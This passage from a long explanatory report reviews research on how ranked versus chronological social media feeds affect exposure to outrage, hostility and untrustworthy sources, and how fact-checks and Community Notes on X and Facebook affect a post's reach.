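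The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to support the Democratic Party (56%, compared with 43% in a 2020 national survey). They also had to look at every tweet. The results therefore describe what Twitter showed this group, which may differ somewhat from what Twitter users in general read.

### A feed built from what people said they wanted

Participants only slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the service with a ranked feed. The ranking program therefore seems to have satisfied people's revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want) better than their stated ones (what they say they want).

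To see what a feed based on stated preferences would contain, Milli and her co-authors re-ranked the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated. A tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness. However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed removed attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could therefore be calmer but more one-sided.

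The researchers avoided this problem by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. Hostile tweets became much rarer, and people did not see more from their own side. But these feeds drew on only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's program had picked about half of them for engagement. A platform could choose from thousands, including more civil tweets by political opponents, so the trade-off might be milder.

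### Moral outrage on Bluesky

Bluesky, a service much like Twitter, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. William Brady of Northwestern University, who led the 2017 study of moral-emotional words, used this to test ranking programs that his team had written. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers recruited 2,000 Americans who used Bluesky and identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the presidential election of November 2024, each person used one of three feeds, which the researchers assigned at random:

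- a chronological feed, as the baseline;
- an engagement-based feed, which imitated those of X and Meta by showing the posts most likely to draw reactions;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of the small number of users who post extreme material very often.

The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Northwestern's business school, nearly a quarter of posts on Bluesky included political language and 6% were toxic. Almost 16% appealed to group loyalty, moral judgement or strong feeling, which the researchers call in-group, moral or emotional content.

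The engagement-based feed showed more of all these kinds of content than the chronological one, and the gap widened after the election. Northwestern University reports that the largest increases were in moral outrage and political content, about 37% before the vote and nearly 80% after it. If 10 of every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, the engagement-based feed would have had about 14 before the vote and nearly 18 after it. Kellogg Insight gives a separate figure of 57.3% for the increase in political posts after the election.

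The researchers assigned feeds at random and had written the programs themselves, so the ranking must have caused the difference. This experiment is the clearest evidence that engagement-based ranking shows people more emotional material. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports similar results from four experiments with 7,295 people in a simulated social network. Engagement-based ranking also made moral and emotional political posts more common in that network's feed than in the material it drew on.

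Posts that express outrage are close to what most people mean by sensational, though political posts can be dull. The published accounts of the Bluesky experiment give no results for accuracy or source reliability. McLoughlin and her colleagues found that links to misinformation sources provoke more outrage than other links. A feed that shows more outrage might therefore also show more misinformation, but the Bluesky experiment did not test this.

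Participants with the engagement-based feed did not differ significantly from the others in how they posted, liked or shared. Hardly any of them reacted to toxic, moral or emotional posts at all. Brady's explanation is that small groups of very active people produce most of the extreme posts and most of the reactions to them. A ranking program that learns from those reactions then shows the posts to many people who would never have reacted to them. If he is right, high engagement with outrage on a platform is weak evidence of what its typical user likes.

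The engagement-based feed also led people to overestimate how much others in their network disliked the other party. It made them less accurate about how acceptable others found toxic posts too, but the university's two accounts differ on the direction of the error. In Northwestern's release, Brady says that users underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant than it was. The second version is more likely to be correct, because the release calls the direction unexpected and because that version fits Brady's suggestion that toxic posts tend to appear alongside angry objections, which make people think that nobody approves.

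The redesigned feed showed less toxic and outraged content than the engagement-based one before and after the election. After the election, its users also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. This is evidence against the common assumption that a calmer feed would bore people, although reported enjoyment is not the same as time spent, which is what advertisers pay for.

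It is less clear how the redesigned feed achieved this. Kellogg Insight stresses that the program made no judgements about content and only reduced the reach of accounts that engagement-based ranking usually promotes. According to the university's release, the design also made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. A fall in toxic posts would be expected if the program scored posts for toxicity, but if it only limited very active users, the fall would show how much of the toxicity came from them.

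Bluesky's users lean left, so results may differ on larger and more politically mixed platforms. The experiment also covered only eight weeks around a presidential election, an unusually heated time, and the gap between the feeds might be narrower in an ordinary month.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the posts in users' X feeds with what those users said they cared about. They recruited 715 Americans in September and October 2024, chosen to match the national population in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a standard psychological questionnaire about 19 values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from their "For You" feed, which X ranks, and their "Following" feed, which shows posts from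 accounts they had chosen.

The researchers then rated the values each post expressed. Posts from followed accounts mostly matched the user's values, while the posts that the ranking program was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. The researchers say in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that X favoured posts about upholding tradition, following rules and keeping society safe. It was most likely to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans.

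The researchers attribute the mismatch to replies. Most interactions were likes and reposts, which people gave mainly to posts that matched their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they were often responses to posts people objected to. Because X's formula gave replies far more weight than likes, someone who liked twenty agreeable posts and argued with two infuriating ones would see more infuriating posts.

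This explanation fits the weights that Twitter published in 2023, but the researchers can't confirm it because they only observed people's feeds. Part of the mismatch may come from "For You" including posts by strangers. People choose whom to follow, so even a random selection of strangers' posts would suit them less well. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, told 404 Media that the larger effect on Democrats might reflect a greater supply of right-wing posts on X, or a greater tendency among Democrats to reply to posts they disagree with.

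Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported in August 2026 that X had not formally responded to the research. But Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, replied publicly that the finding was "no longer true". He accepted the researchers' main point about the past, saying that the part of the program that predicts replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" and that X knew angry replies led people to see more ragebait. He said that in the previous month X had multiplied the value of a predicted reply by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its earlier level.

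The change seems likely to help, since it makes replies to strangers count for relatively less. However, neither outlet reported data behind the figure, and the study can't test it because its posts were collected in 2024. Bier's reply is most useful as confirmation from inside the company that ranking by replies had spread infuriating posts.

A post can conflict with someone's values without being sensational, so this evidence is less direct than the results on anger and outrage. For example, a plain announcement of a new police station expresses concern for public safety, and a user who cares more about protecting nature might see it as a mismatch with their values. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* links the results to outrage, but the researchers measured values, and that link depends on the finding about replies.

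### Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram

The main evidence against the third premise comes from Meta's platforms. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with the company during the 2020 US election. From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave randomly chosen, consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, while other participants kept the usual ranked one. They measured people's time on the platforms, the content they saw and, through surveys, their political attitudes.

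Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation* includes the team's summary of the results. The table shows each kind of content's average share of people's feeds and how that share changed when people moved to the chronological feed.

| Kind of content | Facebook share | Facebook change | Instagram share | Instagram change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
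| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, turning ranking off reduced the incivility people saw but increased what they saw from untrustworthy sources, two problems that critics often mention together. The increase would bring the untrustworthy share from 2.6% of posts to about 4.4%. On Instagram, incivility did not fall, and the increase in untrustworthy content was smaller.

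Participants with chronological feeds also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than those with ranked feeds. Their daily use was 37% above that of the average American monthly user, compared with 73% above for the ranked group. If they saw a fifth fewer posts, the number of posts from untrustworthy sources would still have risen by about a third on Facebook, so the increase in those posts' share wasn't only due to a smaller total.

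Meta's program predicts reactions, but it also reduces the reach of sources that repeatedly share misinformation, as Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* explained. A newest-first feed has no such penalty, which is probably why those sources' posts reappeared.

The result is less general than it looks. The researchers called a source untrustworthy if its account had two or more reports against it, which is close to the record Meta uses to decide whose posts to push down. The comparison may therefore have partly measured the effect of Meta's penalty on those accounts. A sensational post from an account without such a record would not have counted as untrustworthy. The experiment also tested Meta's whole system, so it can't show the effect of predicted reactions alone.

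A related experiment removed reshared posts (posts that friends pass on) from Facebook feeds and, like the change to a chronological feed, had mixed effects. It cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6% and more than halved political news, which fits the warning that Facebook's data scientists gave about reshares. But reshares brought people even more content from trustworthy sources, and removing them reduced people's knowledge of the news. According to Platformer, people without reshares also saw more uncivil content.

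### Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the ranked feed in the experiment was not Facebook's normal one. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed, mainly to limit false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, although they had cautioned that a different ranking system might have given different results.

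To estimate the effect of the changes, Bagchi and his co-authors used a separate dataset, which Meta had given researchers, of how often people viewed links to news sites. They sorted more than a thousand of these sites by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for factual reporting. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sites was about 24% lower than in the rest of the year around the experiment. The result was similar with NewsGuard's ratings.

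The experiment found that the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the 68.8% increase expressed as a decrease from the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the temporary changes may account for a considerable part of this gap. If those changes lowered the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the share would have been roughly 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or 78% of the share in the chronological feed. It would still have been lower, but by 22% instead of 41%.

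The true correction could be larger or smaller. The first 40 days of the 91-day experiment came before the election, when the drop in untrustworthy views had not yet begun. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and his co-authors add that false stories about the election may have surged for reasons unrelated to ranking, which might have increased the drop they measured. Their data cover the whole platform without random assignment, so other events that winter could also have affected the data.

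*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes some of the measures. Dean Jackson was an analyst for the congressional committee that investigated the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and a leaked committee memo he helped write covers twelve of the 63. Under one, Facebook reduced a post's reach in proportion to its program's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement. Others pushed down posts with keywords about voter fraud, news pages with low quality scores, and users who repeatedly posted claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

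The dates in the memo complicate the criticism. Facebook turned off the keyword measure on 30 November and several others in December, then restored them after the attack on the Capitol, so they were off for the last weeks of the experiment. Yet the drop that Bagchi and his co-authors measured lasted from November to March, which suggests that other measures, or something besides Meta's changes, also contributed. Outsiders can't settle this without the full list of measures and dates.

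The research team stood by its study. According to Courthouse News, Meta told the editor of *Science*, which had published the study, that the company had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, appointed by the project as an independent observer, said that Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Bagchi and his co-authors note that researchers register their plans before an experiment, but platforms don't have to disclose changes they make during it. A company could therefore improve its feed while it knows researchers are studying it.

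Both sides' results suggest that ranking can reduce the reach of unreliable sources when a company chooses to use it that way. This undermines the simple version of the third premise, that any ranked feed spreads more bad information than a chronological one. But the protection lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Bagchi and his co-authors cite accounts from some Facebook employees that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth.

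### News outlets and activists on X

Researchers can run a similar experiment on X without the company's help, because users can choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They paid each person to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

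Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. These posts, about 268,500 from each type of feed, show how much X's program changed the mix of accounts.

| Posts from or about | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
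| Any political topic | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative politics | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal politics | 32.0% | 33.0% |

After allowing for differences between participants, the researchers estimated that posts by news organisations were 58.1% less common in the ranked feed, and posts by political activists 27.4% more common. Posts in the ranked feed had also already drawn far more reactions, with a median of 933 likes compared with 40 in the chronological feed. This is partly because the newest posts have had little time to collect likes.

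These figures don't show that the ranked feed was less reliable, because the researchers classified accounts by type and political leaning, not by accuracy. The news organisations may include tabloids, and some activists may post careful summaries of court documents. But newspapers and broadcasters have editors accountable for errors, while most activists don't, so the shift probably leaves users with fewer posts that anyone checked before publication.

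Chronological feeds are a useful baseline, but they favour accounts that post often, as many news organisations do. This may explain part of the difference, because a ranked feed that limits repeated posts by one author would reduce the share of posts from news outlets even if it did not penalise news itself.

The Twitter audit of February 2023 shows the same shift. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed its data by account, using 188 left-leaning participants and 188 right-leaning ones with similar backgrounds. Six of the ten accounts that appeared in the most people's chronological feeds were news organisations, including *The New York Times*, the Associated Press and the BBC. None of the top ten in the ranked feeds was a news organisation, and several were right-wing commentators. Elon Musk appeared in the ranked feeds of 179 of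 the 376 participants, compared with the chronological feeds of 94.

Ranking benefited right-leaning accounts more than left-leaning ones. Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts gained visibility if they posted more agitating content or if Musk had replied to them or reposted them. Once the researchers controlled for these factors, along with general posting behaviour and whether Twitter had verified the accounts, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage. Posting more about politics was associated with less visibility, so the benefit seems to come from an agitating style rather than political content itself.

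This is the closest any of the audits comes to measuring sensational style. But the findings are correlations, so they can't show that an account would gain reach by becoming more agitating. Agitating accounts may differ from calm ones in other ways, such as having more devoted followers.

Most other audits of Twitter and X have measured political leaning, which provides little evidence about sensational posts. Efstratiou and colleagues report that a 2022 study of about two million users, by Twitter staff and academics, found that ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but did not especially favour extreme groups. A 2021 audit using automated accounts that imitated different communities found that the ranked feed showed more niche partisan accounts and fewer sources with readers in both parties. Another audit, which used 120 automated accounts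 during the 2024 election, found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to users who did not follow them.

### Changes in users' opinions

The third premise is about what people see, but much of the public argument is about whether this changes what they think. On Facebook and Instagram, using a chronological feed for three months did not significantly change people's political polarisation, knowledge or other key attitudes. On X, whether the feed changed what people thought depended on which feed they had used before.

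About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had been using the chronological feed. The researchers switched some of them to the ranked feed, and this group became more engaged with X and moved about 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on a combined measure of views on current issues. For example, 40.9% of them held a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switched group's party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not change. Participants who went from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no significant change in any of these opinions.

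Gauthier and colleagues suggest a reason for the asymmetry. People who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, whose posts would then have stayed in their feeds even with ranking off. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since nearly everyone on Facebook had used a ranked feed for years before the experiment. But people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from the rest. They were older and better educated on average, for example, and may also have differed in ways the researchers could not observe. Clementson cites the two experiments as evidence that the effects on opinion vary with platform, population and time.

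Hostile posts may have faster effects. Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation* describes an experiment in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X. Changing people's exposure to hostile political posts altered their feelings about the opposing party within days. None of these experiments tested the critics' further argument that ranked feeds make people believe more false claims by showing them more sensational posts.

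### Results by type of content

The table compares what ranked and chronological feeds showed. For Facebook and Instagram, it restates the published changes with the chronological feed as the baseline. The figures in standard deviations can't be compared directly with the percentages.

| Platform and date | What researchers measured | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotion and hostility** | | |
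| Twitter, February 2023 | Anger in tweets | 0.47 standard deviations higher |
| Twitter, February 2023 | Hostility towards the other side | 0.24 standard deviations higher |
| Bluesky, autumn 2024 | Moral outrage and political content | About 37% more before the election, nearly 80% more after |
| Facebook, autumn 2020 | Uncivil posts | About 75% more |
| Instagram, autumn 2020 | Uncivil posts | No increase |
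| X, autumn 2024 | Posts at odds with the user's values | More likely to appear |
| **Sources** | | |
| Facebook, autumn 2020 | Posts from untrustworthy sources | About 41% fewer, perhaps 22% fewer without the emergency measures |
| Instagram, autumn 2020 | Posts from untrustworthy sources | About 18% fewer |
| X, summer 2023 | Posts by news organisations | About 58% fewer |
| X, summer 2023 | Posts by political activists | About 27% more |

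The evidence that ranking increases emotion and hostility is fairly consistent across audits and experiments on three platforms, with Instagram as the exception. These studies covered both the companies' own ranking programs and one that researchers wrote. There is much less evidence on unreliable sources, and it suggests that ranking reduces exposure to them. Only the Meta experiment measured reliability directly, and Meta's system was deliberately pushing down accounts with a record of sharing misinformation. Researchers have not published a comparable test of a feed that ranks only by predicted reactions, where unreliable sources might do better.

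## What a fact-check does to a post's reach

In 2020 Meta's ranked feeds showed fewer posts from untrustworthy sources than its chronological ones, probably because the company was reducing the reach of accounts that had repeatedly shared misinformation. Such penalties are possible only if someone has checked those accounts' posts. The critics' fourth premise is that fact-checks come too late, or cover too few posts, to offset the extra reach that ranking gives to sensational material. The evidence largely supports them on both points, although an early check can have a large effect.

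### Labels, demotion, removal and notes

A fact-check can affect a post's reach inside the feed only if the platform connects the two. Platforms do this in four main ways.

| Method | Effect on the ranking score | How reach changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Label:** the platform puts a warning and a link to the fact-check on the post | None directly | Readers who see the warning may react less |
| **Demotion:** the platform lowers the scores of the post or of everything its author posts | Direct | Fewer people see the post, whatever its readers think of it |
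| **Removal:** the platform or the author deletes the post | The post leaves the ranking altogether | The post gets no more views |
| **User note:** the platform shows a correction that other users have written and approved | None directly | Readers who see the note may react less |

According to the news site Indicator, in 2022 and early 2023 Facebook put prominent labels on posts that fact-checkers rated false, and used the rating as a signal to show those posts to fewer people. Meta has not disclosed how it calculates the reduction, but a small one could still leave a sensational post ranked above a calm one. With Twitter's 2023 weights, the sensational post about lead in the school's water scored 0.31 and the calm one 0.1025, so a demotion would have to remove more than two-thirds of the sensational post's score to put it below the calm one.

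Facebook's penalty for accounts that repeatedly share false news avoids the problem of delay, because it lowers the scores of an account's new posts from the start. But it also affects the account's accurate posts and makes a wrong verdict more harmful. Reason, an American magazine, reported that one of its articles, which criticised a study of mask mandates in schools, carried a Facebook warning about the penalty. The author objected that the article had never claimed masks don't work, and that a similar article by another journalist had no label.

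The ranking formula X published in 2023 had no term for Community Notes. So, as far as outsiders can tell, a note lowers a post's score only by changing what readers do. If they repost it less, the ranking model may predict fewer reposts from the next viewers. A note could also raise the score by provoking angry replies, because the formula gives replies heavy weight.

### Reposts after a note appears

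Contributors to X's Community Notes need an account at least six months old and a verified phone number, and must earn the right to write notes by rating other people's. A note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and stays hidden from the public until enough contributors find it helpful, including people who have tended to rate notes differently from each other in the past. This "bridging" rule is meant to stop one political side from approving its own notes.

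In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) measured how reposts change when a fact-checking note becomes visible on a post. They collected minute-by-minute repost counts for 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They paired each post whose note appeared with one whose note never did, matching them on features such as topic, tone and the author's number of followers. Before the notes appeared, reposts in the two groups followed the same trend.

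After the notes appeared, the posts got an estimated 62.0% fewer reposts than they would have had without notes. The reduction was 38.6% in the first hour and grew to 68.2% by the twelfth. It was larger for unverified accounts and those with fewer followers, so notes seem to work less well on the accounts that already have the most reach.

One weakness of the design is that raters probably agree most easily on notes about plainly false posts, whose spread may slow for other reasons, such as news reports that debunk them. The matching trends before the notes appeared make this less likely but can't rule it out.

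Reposts are only part of reach. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fact-checking notes cut reposts by about half but reduced replies and views by less. This may be because notes mainly discourage people from passing a post on, while the author's followers can still see it. The fall in replies suggests that notes do not usually backfire by starting arguments.

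Some authors delete a post after it is fact-checked, which ends its reach. Chuai and colleagues found that 17.3% of posts with visible notes later disappeared, compared with 9.8% of posts whose notes stayed hidden. Authors may do this out of concern for their reputation.

### The hours before a note appears

A post must attract attention before anyone checks it. A contributor then has to find sources and write a fact-checking note, and raters with different views have to read it and agree. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), which examined about 30,000 notes on health posts, found that the median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours. For notes that got a verdict, the voting took another 7.2 hours.

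Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its visible note, and an average of 61.4 hours. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, who used notes from 2023 to May 2025, found an average of 65.7 hours. The averages are much higher than the median because some notes take many days to appear. But posts that eventually got a visible note received half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours.

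Suppose that the false post about three dead children would eventually get 100,000 views, and that half of the remaining views arrive every 6.25 hours. After t hours, the number still to come is

100,000 × 0.5^(t/6.25)

The table shows what a note could prevent if it cut all later views by 62%.

| Note appears after | Views already gathered | Views the note prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 19,900 | 49,700 |
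| 6.25 hours | 50,000 | 31,000 |
| 18.1 hours (the median) | 86,600 | 8,300 |
| 61.4 hours (the average) | 99,900 | 70 |

With the median delay, the post still gets about 92% of the views it would have had without a note. Real posts do not fade this smoothly, and some revive when a famous account shares them, in which case a late note would prevent more views. But the example also overstates the effect of notes by applying the reduction in reposts to views, which fall by less, and by assuming that a late note works as well as an early one. Chuai and colleagues estimated that notes cut reposts by 68.0% if they appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post, but by only 46.1% after 20 to 24 hours. They concluded that notes were unlikely to have a meaningful effect on a post's total reposts.

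Professional fact-checkers may not be faster, since a thorough investigation can take days. An article in the newsletter Popular Information, cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, found that most fact-checks in Facebook's programme came far too late to make a difference.

### The share of posts that get a note

Most Community Notes on X never become visible. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) covers 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024, of which 10.0% became visible. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that 11.5% of about 1.8 million notes reached agreement on publication.

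A visible note may also disappear if new ratings change the balance of opinion, since X does not fix a note's status until two weeks after it is written. Chuai and colleagues reported that notes tended to stay up once they appeared, but *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of visible notes later disappeared, so only about 7% of all notes appeared and stayed up.

These percentages exaggerate how many misleading posts go uncorrected. Posts with notes had 1.9 on average, and one visible note is enough to correct a post. Some contributors also write a note only to argue that a post doesn't need one, and X never shows those notes to the public.

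Coverage is worse in smaller languages. *Community Notes* (2025) found that raters approved 10.9% of notes in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but only 5.83% of Polish notes. In 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, they approved none. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the approved share has also broadly declined since May 2024, and suggests that contributors may give up if most of their notes never appear.

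Very few posts get even a hidden note. In Chuai and colleagues' data, contributors wrote notes on an average of 386 English-language posts a day, when people were posting roughly 500 million tweets a day in all languages. But a small share of posts gets most of the views, so whether contributors choose widely seen posts matters more than how many they choose.

*Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) compares the notes contributors write on X posts with the notes users ask for. Since June 2024, any X user has been able to request a note on a post. If enough people do so within 24 hours of the post's publication, X shows the requests to "Top Writers", contributors with a good record of writing helpful notes. The study covers 558,190 notes and the same number of requests, made between June 2024 and May 2025.

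| Average for the post | Posts with requests | Posts with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 4.76 million | 2.24 million |
| Reposts | 5,284 | 2,646 |
| Replies | 3,063 | 1,111 |

On average, the posts that users ask to have checked have more than twice as many views as those that contributors choose. The gap is largest in reply counts, which suggests that users want checks on posts that start arguments. These averages overstate the difference between typical posts, though, because a post with 500 requests could appear in the data 500 times. Both groups of posts are far more popular than ordinary posts, so contributors do not ignore reach.

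Requests led Top Writers to write notes sooner. But users made nearly nine requests for every note contributors wrote, so most requests would go unanswered even if the posts were better chosen.

### AI writers and reused notes

Artificial intelligence has made notes easier to produce. X now lets AI programs submit notes, which human contributors then rate. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a field test on X in which raters rated AI-written notes more favourably than human-written notes on the same posts. According to the paper, the main constraint is now the raters' time, because people must still judge whether each note is accurate, fits the post and is useful.

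Reusing notes is one way to save that time. X already shows a note about a picture or video on other posts that contain it. Arora and her colleagues tested whether this could work for written claims, and across two platforms. They searched Bluesky over two weeks for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X in the last week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 matches between a claim and a post.

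In 438 of the 916 cases, a helpful note already existed on X when the Bluesky post appeared, so the correction could have been immediate. For the rest, the median wait would have been about half a day. Reusing notes would be the most direct way to reduce the delay, but it works only for claims that people repeat. When the researchers tested their automated matching system on new posts, only 72.6% of the matches it proposed were correct, so more than a quarter of the notes would have appeared on the wrong posts.

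### Professional fact-checks on Facebook

The best evidence on professional fact-checks comes from Agence France-Presse (AFP), a French news agency and one of Facebook's fact-checking partners. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) covers AFP's work from December 2021 to June 2023. One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker on AFP's team and recorded the stories that colleagues proposed at daily meetings. The team left some of these unchecked, often because it lacked time or couldn't find definitive evidence, and the researchers compared them with the stories it did check.

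Fact-checks reduced the circulation of the misinformation by about 8%. The effect came only from stories that AFP rated "False", and milder verdicts seem to have made no difference. People who had posted about the checked stories were also more than twice as likely to delete their posts, and they became less likely to share misinformation later.

The 8% and the 62% for notes on X are not directly comparable. Chuai and colleagues measured how much a note slowed reposts of the post it appeared on, over the next few hours. Cage and colleagues measured the circulation of misinformation stories. Many people can post the same story separately, so it can keep spreading through posts that nobody has labelled.

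It is unclear how much of the 8% comes from Facebook's demotion. Indicator reports that part of it may come from users' own behaviour, which would fit the increase in deletions. The comparison is also imperfect, because stories AFP dropped for lack of evidence may be less plainly false than those it checked. If plainly false stories fade sooner on their own, the 8% is too high.

### Fact-checks and true news

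A fact-check can also reduce the spread of accurate posts. *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm campaign. Participants saw four political tweets, two true and two false, and could share one of them on their own accounts. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four interventions before they could share, or to none. The table gives sharing rates calculated from the changes the researchers reported.

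| Before sharing, participants | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the choice | 28% | 30% |
| Had to click once more to confirm | 24.4% | No effect |
| Read a warning that false news was circulating | 16.5% | 38.1% |
| Could read fact-checks of the two false tweets | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Rated the tweets' accuracy and political slant | 13.9% | No effect |

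Offering fact-checks halved the sharing of false tweets, but it also cut the sharing of true ones by about a quarter, even though the fact-checks contained nothing against them. The warning reduced the sharing of false tweets almost as much and increased the sharing of true ones. False tweets made up 48% of what people shared with no intervention, 39% with the fact-checks and 30% with the warning.

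To explain these results, the researchers used a mathematical model in which people share to persuade others, show loyalty to their party and protect their reputation for being well informed. The fact-checks worked mainly by making people think about their reputation and by making sharing more trouble, and hardly at all by changing beliefs about which tweets were accurate. The extra trouble applies to true and false tweets alike, which may explain why both spread less.

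This experiment measured the effect of fact-checks that people saw before deciding whether to share a post. In a real feed, most people see a post before anyone has checked it, so fact-checks would help less and would also do less harm to true news.

*Fighting misinformation with truth*, a June 2026 column for the economics site VoxEU, describes a larger experiment with 10,000 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The experiment again found that prompting people to think before they share can work better than fact-checks. The interventions were much more effective when participants also saw uncontroversial true news, which they could reliably distinguish from false news. Prompts may therefore do less in X's ranked feed, which shows far fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological one.

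### Meta's change and rules on demotion

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with user notes. He said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and "have destroyed more trust than they have created". Indicator says that he gave no evidence for this and that viral hoaxes have since made a comeback, though its reporter helped to set up the programme in 2016, so the claim about hoaxes calls for some caution. Surveys cited by Chuai and colleagues do show distrust of fact-checkers, with half of American adults, and 70% of Republicans, saying that they were biased.

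The change affected how posts are ranked as well as who checks them. Meta said in March 2025 that a note, unlike a fact-checker's rating, would not reduce a post's distribution. In the United States, the effect of a correction on a Facebook post's reach now depends on how readers react to it, as on X. Elsewhere the professional fact-checking programme continues, and Meta has renewed many of its contracts until the end of 2026, often for much less money. It still plans to introduce notes worldwide. TikTok and YouTube have also adopted or tested notes.

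In its 2024 guidelines on elections, issued under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission suggested that large platforms reduce the prominence of posts that fact-checkers have found false and of accounts that have repeatedly spread disinformation. In July 2025 the UK House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee recommended that the government require platforms to demote posts that fact-checkers have found misleading, if those posts could cause significant harm.

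Both proposals would make a fact-check part of the ranking score, but neither would speed up fact-checking or extend it to more posts. Penalising repeat spreaders avoids the delay but also demotes some of their accurate posts. Demotion also needs verdicts, and if Meta's contracts lapse, platforms and regulators will have to decide whether notes should count as verdicts.

### Three meanings of "whether or not it has been fact-checked"

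Usually the phrase means that no check exists, and the post competes for reach mainly on its predicted reactions.

Sometimes a platform shows a fact-check but doesn't use it to rank posts. On X, and on Facebook in the United States, a visible note reduces a sensational post's reach only to the extent that it changes how readers react to the post.

Some fact-checks lower a post's ranking, such as the "false" ratings that Meta's partners give outside the United States. This reduces the post's reach, but usually after most of its eventual audience has seen it.

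An accurate post doesn't gain much from a check in any of these cases. X publicly shows only the notes that call a post misleading, so the parents' warning about lead would get no extra reach if contributors confirmed it. Probably nobody would request a check of the dull false post, which tells parents that the water is within the legal limit.

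## How ranking changes what people post

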